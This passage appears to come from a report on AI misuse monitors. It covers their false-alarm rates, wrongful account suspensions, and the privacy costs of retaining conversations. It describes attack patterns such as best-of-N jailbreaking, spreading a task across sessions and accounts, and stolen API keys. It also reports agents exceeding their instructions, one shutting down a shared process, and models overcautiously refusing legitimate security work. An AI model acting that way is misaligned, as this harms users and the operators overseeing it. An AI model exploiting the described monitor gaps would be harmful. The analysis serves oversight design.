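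The tests also differ in whether a failed attempt counts as an attack, and Hu and colleagues kept each dataset's own definition. Suppose a monitor flags 100 conversations, of which 60 are successful attacks, 25 are attempts that the model refused and 15 are innocent. Its precision is 85% if failed attempts count as attacks and 60% if they don't.

The choice of innocent conversations can matter just as much. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in AI agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors. One had an AUC of 0.88 but flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions and 39% of hard negatives. If 2% of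 sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

The same monitor's false-positive rate can vary widely between tests. Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of innocent sessions in one collection and 31.3% in another. At a 2% attack rate, these figures imply precisions of 32% and 5.4%. The second collection contained deliberately difficult innocent sessions, but a company's own traffic might also contain difficult ones.

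*Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends a better test for detectors that read a model's internal activity. Researchers first set a strict limit on false alarms, then report how many attacks of each kind the detector catches within that limit. They also check the false-alarm rate on traffic like that of the service where the detector will run.

### Checking every turn

Hu and colleagues' detector gave one verdict per conversation, whereas a monitor that has to intervene in time may check after every message. If each check has a probability $f$ of wrongly flagging an innocent conversation, and the errors are independent of one another, the probability of at least one false alarm in $T$ checks is

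$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

With $f = 2.8\%$, the chance of at least one false alarm is 13% after five checks, 25% after ten and 43% after 20. To keep that chance at 2.8% for a conversation of ten checks, the shop would need a false alarm rate of about 0.28% per check. For half of its flags to be right at the assumed base rate, it would need a rate of about 0.009% per check.

Independence is an unrealistic assumption. Successive checks cover mostly the same text, so a conversation that isn't flagged at the fifth message probably won't be flagged at the sixth. If all ten verdicts always agreed, the rate would stay at 2.8%. Whatever the dependence, the probability lies between $f$ and $Tf$, here between 2.8% and 28%. That range is too wide to plan with, so an operator has to measure false alarms over whole conversations, with the monitor running as it would in live use.

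The same formula applies to a person's conversations over a year. Someone who has 300 innocent conversations, each with an independent 2.8% chance of a false flag, can expect about eight flags and has a 99% chance of at least three. A provider that suspended accounts after three flags would suspend almost all of its frequent users. At the lower rate of 0.092%, the same person has a 24% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.3% chance of at least three.

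False alarms are unlikely to be spread this evenly across users. A person's conversations tend to resemble one another, so many users may never trigger a flag while a few trigger one every week. Requiring several flags before suspending an account would protect the first group but do little for someone whose job regularly sets off the monitor.

### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, described in October 2026 what happened when reviewers examined alarms from a monitor it had tested on its own staff's use of AI agents. The monitor reconstructs the sequence of requests, actions and results in a session and looks for cyber misuse. Reviewers reached these verdicts on 610 flagged sessions:

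| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 undecided cases were real, precision would be only 8%. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that involved the same steps as an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and fixing broken systems. The monitor's confidence poorly predicted which flags were right. In some of the confirmed cases, an agent exceeded its instructions, so fewer than 21 may have involved a user misusing an agent.

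The 3.4% is close to the 3.2% in the calculation above only by coincidence. Snowflake does not give the total number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate the false-positive rate, and reviewing only flagged sessions does not show how many attacks the monitor missed. Snowflake warns that these figures do not represent accuracy in production, because the monitor selected the sample and the reviewers used a conservative standard.

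Another Snowflake article reports more encouraging results for the system, which by then had a second stage that considers a person's role and permissions. In about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems, the monitor initially found risky activity by every participant, but it raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. In about 12,000 agent runs by other engineers, it flagged three people. One case was real, as an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a shared cloud workspace. The other two were doing ordinary software development that looked like someone mapping a network.

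One correct flag in three is much better than one in 29, but the first figure counts people and the second counts sessions. Three people are also too few to establish a rate. Snowflake now runs the monitor on about 18,000 agent runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36.

A vendor's internal sample like this is good evidence about which kinds of work set off a monitor and how much a reviewer can learn from extra context, but weak evidence about the false alarm rate elsewhere. Snowflake's staff do far more security work than a shop's customers, which would tend to raise the number of false alarms. However, Snowflake also knows who its employees are and what they are allowed to do, while the operator of a public chatbot usually has to rely on what users say about themselves.

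### Users whom monitors flag by mistake

Security researchers are the clearest example of people whose normal work resembles an attack, so Hu and colleagues included 190 innocent discussions of security testing among the hard negatives in their test. Novelists can also be mistaken for attackers, since role play and fiction accounted for many of the false alarms from Corll's formula.

Clinicians probably trigger false alarms too. A nurse might ask what a drug does, then what dose is dangerous, then how quickly an overdose takes effect, with each question going slightly further than the last. There is much less evidence about clinicians, however. Hu and colleagues' list of hard negatives has no category for medicine. The closest evidence is that false alarms from the forecasting system RECAST varied widely by subject.

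People who rephrase a question after a refusal can also set off false alarms, because persistence after refusal is one of the attack strategies on which Hu and colleagues trained their detector. The refusal may itself have been a mistake. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) lists harmless requests that filters wrongly flagged, alongside the harmful requests they resemble, and warns that some filters restrict conversation too much. Someone wrongly refused will naturally try other words, and a detector can then mistake them for an attacker. Hu and colleagues' test also includes 390 short conversations with polite follow-ups, because a detector can confuse an ordinary thank-you with an attacker's next message after a refusal.

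False alarm rates may differ between languages. The rule-based monitor in *SpecGuard* flagged 10.7% of innocent conversations in English and 2.8% in Chinese. The difference might come from the monitor's text patterns or from the two sets of conversations, so it does not show that English speakers would generally get more false alarms. People writing in a second language might reword questions more often and so look more persistent, but this is a guess. Hu and colleagues, *DeepContext* and Corll do not break down false alarms by users' language or background, so their overall rates could hide a much higher rate for a small group.

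### Refused help and reviewers' time

The most immediate harm from a false alarm is that someone doesn't get help with legitimate work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* collected complaints from autumn 2026. Game developers said Claude had refused to review the security of their own games or help them write anti-cheat software, and another user said it had refused to analyse an ordinary Windows crash. Tom's Hardware could not establish what caused the refusals, and some may have come from a reported rule against copying existing games. These safeguards also target particular subjects rather than manipulation over many turns, but the complaints still illustrate how a wrong decision can affect users.

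Some systems reduce the harm from false alarms. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handles requests that its classifiers flag as cybersecurity. If the user is on one of the newer models covered by this rule, the tool reruns the request on the older Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, but the session stays on the older model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can also lower the quality of later answers.

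Sending flags to human reviewers moves part of the burden to the operator. If each of the 28,893 flags in the base-rate example takes five minutes to review, the reviews take about 2,400 hours, which is a month's work for 15 people. Reviewers spend two hours and 37 minutes for each manipulative conversation they find. With a false-positive rate of 0.092%, the total falls to about 150 hours.

Five minutes may be too low an estimate. Snowflake's reviewers had to examine the original request, the agent's actions, the outcome and any evidence of authorisation. A reviewer who sees only the transcript of the kettle conversation can't tell whether a manager approved the refund any better than the monitor can.

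### Suspended accounts and appeals

Losing an account is much worse than losing one answer. The Vietnamese business site CafeF reported in *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) that on 23 October 2026 OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who posts as log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had posted about gaining full control of the software on their own Samsung television. OpenAI cited "Cyber Abuse" in its email without naming a specific activity, and included an appeal button. The researcher put the loss at about $500.

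The first-hand evidence is log4j's post on X, which Koebler (2026) links to in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*. It describes what log4j experienced but doesn't show why OpenAI acted. The researcher denies using OpenAI's tools to look for or exploit vulnerabilities, and says the work was only reverse engineering, or taking finished software apart to learn how it works. By 28 October, according to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the ban. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* also notes that there is no evidence that the work on televisions triggered it.

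There is better evidence that OpenAI made mistakes of this kind in general. Koebler quotes an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who wrote that the blocks on reverse engineering were "mostly accidental" and that the company was fixing them. He attributed the blocks to the difficulty of deciding what to allow, and said OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its programming tool.

Other users have described similar experiences on OpenAI's forum. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a developer writes that OpenAI deactivated an account in June 2026 after a team tested the security of its own app, and that OpenAI then rejected the appeal. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* is by a user who had been building a tool to export customer records from their own service. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a web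 developer reports getting a warning after doing only routine page design. These posts give only the users' side, and some users may be leaving things out.

Appeals are supposed to correct such mistakes, but users' experiences vary. CafeF reports one user who said they received a form-letter rejection in under an hour, and another who said they recovered their account in about 20 minutes by appealing repeatedly. Kiến Thức found that the providers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had not published a uniform deadline for deciding appeals. It advises users to export their data regularly, because a suspension can cut them off from their past conversations.

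Anthropic publishes some totals, which cover bans for all reasons:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The earlier figures come from the January edition of Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), and the later ones from the July update (Anthropic, 2026). Bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Successful appeals may have risen faster because Anthropic made proportionally more mistakes, or because it reviewed appeals more generously.

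The totals give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4% of the bans in the same period, but about 96% of banned users never appealed. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as those with one, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably far too high, since someone who has set up hundreds of fake accounts has less reason to appeal than an innocent customer. Some appeals may have been wrongly rejected. The totals also include people banned for using Claude from unsupported countries, so they don't measure how often monitors wrongly detect manipulation.

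Providers can prevent some false alarms by learning more about the user in advance. CafeF describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which reduces refusals for security professionals the company has verified. Verification provides some of the context that helped Snowflake, but a hobbyist with a television may not qualify for the programme.

Users who find the restrictions too unpredictable can leave. IBTimes UK reports that Matt Brown, a security consultant, is investing in hardware and alternative models because of overcautious safeguards, and log4j bought more machines to run AI at home. Once users move to a model on their own computer, the provider can no longer monitor their conversations.

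### When a flag is worth acting on

Suppose that blocking an innocent conversation costs $C$, that letting a manipulative one continue costs $M$, and that a block prevents all of the harm. If the probability of manipulation is $p$, blocking has the lower expected cost when $pM > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

In the earlier late-refund example, $M$ is £40 and $C$ is £20 in lost goodwill, so the shop should block a conversation only if manipulation is more than 33% likely. When the monitor checks all million conversations, only 3.2% of its flags are right, which is far below that threshold. Blocking every flagged conversation would save £36,840 on 921 refunds but lose about £559,000 in goodwill. If the monitor checks only the 20,000 conversations that ask for late refunds, 63% of its flags are right and blocking is worthwhile. The shop still saves £36,840 and loses only £10,640 in goodwill.

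Low precision is acceptable when the harm is much greater than the cost of a false alarm. After the monitor has checked all million conversations, the probability of manipulation is 3.2% for a flagged conversation and 0.008% for an unflagged one. If the only choices are to block or allow, the right policy therefore depends on the ratio of $M$ to $C$:

| Harm compared with the cost of a wrong block | Cheapest policy |
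|---|---|
| Less than about 30 times | Allow every conversation |
| Between about 30 and 12,300 times | Block the flagged conversations |
| More than about 12,300 times | Block every conversation |

A monitor can therefore help prevent serious harm even if 97% of its flags are wrong. In the last case, the service should not offer that function, because the attacks the monitor misses would do harm that outweighs the function's value to honest users. $C$ depends on how the service responds to a flag. If a wrongful suspension costs the user $500, as log4j estimates, suspending every flagged user makes sense only if each manipulator it stops would have done more than about $15,000 of harm.

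The formula requires the real probability of an attack, and a detector's score usually isn't that. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on a collection in which 49% of the conversations were attacks. Even if its scores were accurate probabilities for that collection, they would be far too high for traffic in which one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. A score of 0.5 would mean a real probability of about 0.1%, and 0.9 would mean about 0.9%. The shop would need a score of about 0.998 to reach the 33% that justifies blocking a refund. Few detectors give reliable probabilities so close to 1, so the shop would have to set its threshold using its own conversations.

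This total also doesn't show who bears the costs. The shop keeps the £40 when it stops a manipulator, but when it wrongly blocks an honest customer with a broken kettle, the customer bears much of the cost. A company that counts only its own losses will set $C$ too low and block too many people.

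## Why providers keep conversations, and the risks to privacy

A monitor can stop the kettle refund with only the five messages of that conversation, which the application sends to the model anyway. Investigating a flag a week later, or noticing that two accounts belong to the same attacker, requires someone to keep conversations after they end. The privacy risks depend largely on which of these jobs the provider wants to do.

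### Three kinds of history

History held during a session lasts only as long as the conversation. A monitor can read the whole session as each request arrives, classify it and discard the text. Any running score can also stay in memory. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes message threads, which handle the main model's history similarly. The server holds the conversation in encrypted memory, never writes it to permanent storage, and deletes it within an hour of its last use.

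A session-level monitor is therefore compatible with zero data retention, in which the provider does not keep prompts or replies after processing a request. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that real-time safety classifiers still check this traffic. The main gap is that some applications drop or summarise old turns to save money, so the monitor can check only what they send.

Keeping conversations after they end lets people do things that a live monitor can't. Reviewers can examine flagged conversations, suspended users can point to what they wrote, and engineers can measure false alarms on real traffic. If investigators discover a new kind of attack in July, they can search June's conversations for it.

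Linking history across accounts adds a record of which conversations come from the same person or group. A cross-session monitor needs this record as well as the stored history.

### Linking sessions and accounts

A provider can easily link sessions under one login, but it has to infer links between different accounts from what those accounts share. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists IP addresses, device identifiers and account information, including payment details, among the data the company uses to detect abuse.

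These inferences can go wrong. In the refund example, all the shop's customers reach the model provider through the shop's single API key, the code that identifies a business customer. Unless the shop passes on an identifier for each customer, the provider sees thousands of unrelated questions about kettles coming from one account.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. This may be worth a closer look if one person asks all of it, but colleagues in an IT department who share a key may be asking these questions as part of their jobs.

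Even a very low error rate can produce many false links because there are so many possible pairs of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so wrongly linking one pair in a billion would create 500 false links. Providers can avoid most of these comparisons by comparing only accounts that already share something, such as an address, but innocent colleagues and housemates share these things too.

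Linking conversations makes the stored data more sensitive, even when the links are accurate. One conversation about a rash, another about a custody hearing and a third about a job application may each reveal little about who wrote them. With all three together, a reader could identify the person and learn a great deal about their life.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 without offering zero data retention by default. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and replies are stored for 30 days on every platform that offers Fable 5 or a similarly capable model. When a business uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the data stays with Amazon or Google. The rule did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or businesses without a zero-retention arrangement.

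According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. To find it, a provider has to compare interactions across time and accounts rather than analyse each one separately and then discard it, so someone has to store the data for a meaningful period.

Some good evidence supports the claim that serious misuse is spread across many requests. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking operation. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. No single request could have revealed the campaign's scale. But at that speed an hour of history would contain thousands of requests, so the campaign is weaker evidence for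 keeping a month of history.

Stolen accounts are a better argument for the rule. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's own systems, data or staff, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The rule affects only organisations that had zero retention. A bank with such an arrangement is unlikely to attack anyone, but if someone steals its key, that person's requests go unrecorded too. It is unclear from "several" how common these attacks are, or how many came through zero-retention customers.

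A threat report from Anthropic (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Every case involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the new 30-day rule does not cover, so the company could detect serious misuse without the rule, at least where its existing terms gave it enough history. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The absence of cases on Fable could mean that the model's extra safeguards worked, that attackers preferred other models, or that Anthropic missed something. Fable was also available for less than three months of the period.

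### How much has to be stored

Some comparisons across sessions need little text. Anthropic's help page gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. A message filter has hundreds of chances to catch this, and a count of refused requests per account would reveal the repetition. A stolen key may show up as a sudden change in how many requests are sent or where they come from.

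A count or a score is much less useful against decomposition. Suppose three requests in three sessions each get a risk score of 0.05. A monitor that keeps only the scores has the same record whether the requests were parts of one attack or questions about cooking, tax and football. Topic labels such as "software weakness" and "remote access" would help more, but someone has to choose the labels before knowing which combinations will matter.

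Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes Clio, a system that finds broad patterns of use without giving staff access to raw conversations. By design, Clio never analyses an individual customer's behaviour, so staff can use it to see that a kind of misuse is becoming common, but not who is responsible.

Keeping the full text of a conversation instead of a summary lets investigators ask questions that nobody thought of at the time. It also lets reviewers check whether a flag was right, which can help clear an innocent user. Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Fable 5, quoted in a Hacker News discussion, that one purpose of the stored data was to reduce false positives. In Snowflake's review of flagged sessions, reviewers dismissed most of the flags after examining what had happened, which supports this use of the data.

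The argument therefore supports keeping text for at least some investigations, but the provider doesn't necessarily have to hold it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced systems that let the customer store the conversations.

### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has not published a reason for choosing 30 days over seven or 90. According to its safety roadmap, it completed an internal report in March 2026 on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, but the report is not public. OpenAI also keeps its ordinary abuse logs for 30 days, so the figure may partly reflect industry habit.

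The right evidence for choosing a retention period would be how far apart related requests came in known attacks, and how long investigators took to notice them. With a 30-day store, a monitor can compare two requests only if they came within 30 days of each other. If nine in ten of the attacks that require linking requests could be recognised within a week, a seven-day store would be enough to catch most of them, and would hold less than a quarter as much text. If most took two months to recognise, 30 days would be too short.

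Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer than thirty days, so its thirty-day store only has to cover enough of a campaign to produce the first flag. This makes a shorter period more plausible, though outsiders couldn't judge until a company published data on past attacks.

### Objections from businesses

In its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and could harm its business if competitors did not follow.

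Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported, citing The Verge, that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within days of the model's release. One worry, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, was that a safety flag could give a rival company access to Microsoft's customer data during an investigation. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* explains that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private test questions. Many other businesses also declined to use the model.

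Regulated businesses object partly to who might read the data. Law firms hold privileged material, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold safety reports. In Anthropic's consultations, many such customers said that anyone reviewing a flag had to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared for the work. Storage was a problem even if nobody read the data, because a company has to notify its clients and update contracts when it adds another firm that holds their information.

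Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises the further concern that safety monitoring is now closely linked to potential government access to data. A firm that accepts Anthropic searching its records for hackers may still object to a government reading them.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. By late November 2026, selected customers could use Fable 5 and its two successors with zero retention for their own internal applications, until the customer-held alternative was ready. This somewhat weakens the original argument, because Anthropic evidently judged that it could go without stored history for some customers for some months. However, it chose which customers to trust and can withdraw the option.

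### Current retention terms

The 30-day rule makes little difference to most people, because providers keep their conversations for much longer. ChatGPT and Claude both save chats so that users can return to them. The table summarises the companies' terms.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for safety, fraud or legal reasons |
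| Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | For a period the customer's administrators set; deleted chats up to 30 days | Longer for legal reasons or to prevent harm |
| Claude for business, chat | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
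| OpenAI API | Abuse logs up to 30 days | Longer for legal reasons or to prevent harm; zero retention with approval |
| Claude API | Not kept by default, but 30 days for the most capable models | Flagged text up to 2 years, even with zero retention |

The terms for personal plans come from OpenAI's European policy and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy of a Claude user's chats for up to five years if the user agrees to let it train on them. The terms for business chat come from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The Anthropic page gives a retention period of up to 30 days for the Claude API, but the table uses the default from Anthropic's newer developer documentation.

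According to *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI added the exception for preventing harm to the terms of its business chat products in May 2026. Before then, the terms gave OpenAI less freedom to keep deleted chats beyond 30 days.

Developers have a few more choices. OpenAI's API documentation describes Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs, except in rare cases involving images and files, but still allows features that store conversations. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must warn the customer in writing, and may then keep and read the conversations that its classifiers flag.

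Because of these exceptions, a false alarm can deny a user privacy as well as an answer. The person in the previous section could expect about eight false flags a year. If a provider kept each flagged conversation for two years, it would hold about 17 of that person's conversations, even if they deleted every chat immediately. At the much lower false-flag rate of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, it would usually hold none.

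### What can happen to a stored conversation

A person may read a retained conversation. By default, no Anthropic employee can open retained conversations with its most capable models. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. These controls are sensible, but reviewers see the conversations that look worst, so a nurse's questions about overdoses are more likely to be read by a person than a request for a cake recipe.

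Employers may read the conversations their employees have with a chatbot at work. ConductAtlas reports that since May 2026, administrators of OpenAI's business workspaces have been able to view, export and delete any employee's conversations. An employee who asks a chatbot about a grievance with their manager may not realise that their employer can read the conversation.

Outsiders may gain access to stored conversations. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories. Such a breach exposes everything stored at the time, so a shorter retention period limits the damage even if security fails completely.

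The company may find another use for the data. Under its European policy, OpenAI uses past chats to choose which advertisements to show users of its free and cheapest plans, if they consent. Advertising has a different purpose and legal basis from safety monitoring, but both can use the same conversations. Anthropic promised not to use the data stored under the 30-day rule for training or any other purpose unrelated to safety. Such a promise protects users only while the company keeps it, and the change to OpenAI's business terms shows that retention terms can change after customers have signed up.

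Conversations also contain information about people who never agreed to have it stored. Someone who asks for advice about a sister's drinking puts information about her health into the log. The sister probably doesn't know the record exists, so she can't ask the provider to delete it. The user may delete the chat, but the provider could still keep it if it was flagged. Some features collect data about third parties more directly. If a ChatGPT user connects their address book, OpenAI uploads it, checks which contacts use its services, and tells the user if any of the others join later.

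Finally, the provider may give the conversation to government authorities. OpenAI's policy allows it to share personal data with them when the law requires it, but also to detect illegal activity, to protect the public, or if OpenAI decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. A false alarm could therefore in principle lead to disclosure without a court order, although the policy limits sharing to what the law permits.

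### The New York Times preservation order

A court can override a company's schedule for deleting conversations. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In May 2025, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of chats that users had erased themselves.

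The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Businesses with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving new output from accounts connected with nearly 90 web domains listed by the publishers, wherever the users were. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the older logs and that it was not turning them over to anyone.

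The publishers did get access to other conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion private conversations and later 20 million. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to provide the 20 million, and OpenAI appealed to the district judge, then complied after the ruling. Before providing the conversations, OpenAI used a process intended to remove or mask personal details, and it restricted how the Times could copy them. OpenAI complains that the magistrate judge relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

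OpenAI is a party to the dispute and its account is one-sided, but the basic facts still show a serious loss of privacy. One side's lawyers gained access to the conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Masking names and addresses helps, but a person who describes an unusual job, a small town and a rare illness may still be recognisable.

The case also shows that a promise to delete data after 30 days holds only if no court orders the company to keep the data, which a court can do only while the data still exists. Encryption and access controls reduce many of the other risks of a safety log, but a judge can still order a company that holds the keys to decrypt the data.

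### Safety logs under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a safety log if it relates to an identifiable person. The GDPR still applies to a log without the user's name if an account number or the text itself could identify them.

A company needs a legal basis for keeping the log. In its European policy, OpenAI relies on legal obligations where they exist, and otherwise on its own or others' legitimate interests, such as protecting its services from abuse and fraud. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained the test for legitimate interests in its *Guidelines 1/2024*. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

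Stopping fraud and cyberattacks easily meets the first condition. Necessity is harder to show, because a company must ask whether a less intrusive method would work about as well. A live monitor meets this condition fairly comfortably for manipulation within one session, since it needs no stored text. For attacks across sessions, necessity depends on whether counts, labels or customer-held storage could serve the same purpose. A central store of readable conversations becomes harder to justify as OpenAI and Anthropic show more convincingly that their new systems work.

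Data minimisation, one of the regulation's basic principles, limits a log to what its purpose requires. To investigate late refunds, the shop might keep the customer's claims about an approval, the bot's replies, the risk scores and the order number. It would have no reason to keep the customer's explanation that they needed the money because of a divorce. The two are hard to separate, because a passage that seems irrelevant may turn out to be part of the manipulation. The shop could keep full text for flagged conversations and only scores for the rest.

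Under the principle of storage limitation, a company may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose of the data requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so keeping data for 30 days is not automatically lawful or excessive. Anthropic's seven-year limit for safety scores looks harder to defend than its 30-day rule. The flagged text may be deleted after two years, which could leave a score attached to a user for another five with no transcript to check it against. If the score was wrong, the user would struggle to prove it. Anthropic might argue that it needs long-term records to recognise repeat offenders, but that argument is stronger for confirmed violations than for automated scores.

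The regulation gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions. It generally forbids processing such data unless a specific exception applies, and a company's legitimate interests alone are not an exception. People discuss all four subjects with chatbots, so a provider can hardly promise that its safety log contains no such data. The provider therefore has to find an exception that fits or design the log to avoid keeping such text.

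Responsibility also depends on the service. For personal ChatGPT accounts in most of Europe, OpenAI's Irish company is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data and answers for it. On the Claude API, Anthropic describes itself as a processor, which handles data on behalf of the business customer. But under the GDPR, a processor that itself decides the purposes of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A provider that keeps a shop's conversations against the shop's wishes, to enforce its own usage policy, is therefore arguably a controller for that use.

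If a company relies on legitimate interests to process users' data, they can object. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A provider would probably refuse an objection from someone it was investigating for fraud. It would have a weaker case for refusing someone whose only link to misuse was a flag that a reviewer had dismissed.

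### Whether monitoring makes people less candid

People who know that a provider may keep and read their conversations might avoid asking about an illness, a debt or a crime they witnessed. If so, monitoring harms people it never flags, and false-positive rates don't measure this harm because the conversations never take place.

The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from outside AI. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance became public. Views fell sharply immediately afterwards. Reading about terrorism is legal, and most of the readers who stayed away had presumably done nothing wrong.

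This result may not apply to chatbots. Penney studied fear of a government, whereas a customer using a shop's chatbot mainly risks an awkward delay. The disclosures were also front-page news for months, while few people read a retention policy. Chatbot users also have a reason to be candid, since a vague question about a symptom gets a vague answer. They may therefore reveal more than they would to a search engine, even if they dislike being monitored.

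Businesses' reactions to the 30-day rule are more recent evidence that retention changes behaviour. Microsoft and the ARC Prize Foundation held back because they did not want Anthropic to store particular information. But both have lawyers who read the terms, and contracts that oblige them to care about retention, so their reactions are little evidence of what a person with a worrying lump will type.

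A provider could test whether telling people it keeps their conversations changes what they ask about by randomly assigning new users to two groups. It would prominently tell one group that it keeps conversations for safety review and the other that it deletes them, then compare how often each group asks about health, money or the law. The provider would have to actually delete the second group's conversations for both statements to be true, but it could count topics during the live session and keep only the totals needed for the comparison.

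## Monitoring without giving the provider access to conversations

After businesses objected to the 30-day rule, OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system meant to compare conversations across sessions without giving the provider's staff access to the text.

### Four separate questions

People use "private" for four different properties of a conversation log: where the text is stored, who holds the encryption keys, what software may read the text, and what information leaves the system after a conversation is flagged. A log can be private in one of these ways without being private in the others.

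Suppose the kettle shop keeps its chat logs in its own cloud account. This does little to keep the logs private from the model provider if the provider's software can read them and send copies to the provider's staff. If the shop also holds the encryption key, it can revoke the software's access, but until it does, the software can still decrypt all the logs.

With Anthropic's customer-managed keys, for example, the customer creates a key in its own cloud account, and Anthropic uses that key to encrypt some of the data it stores. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the customer's audit logs record every operation Anthropic performs with the key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* adds that Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour after the customer disables the key, and cannot recover the data if the customer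 deletes the key. The key protects only data written after it takes effect.

These are real powers that few chatbot customers have had before. But an audit log of this kind shows only that Anthropic used the key, not what happened to the text after decryption, so the customer still needs an answer to the question about software.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

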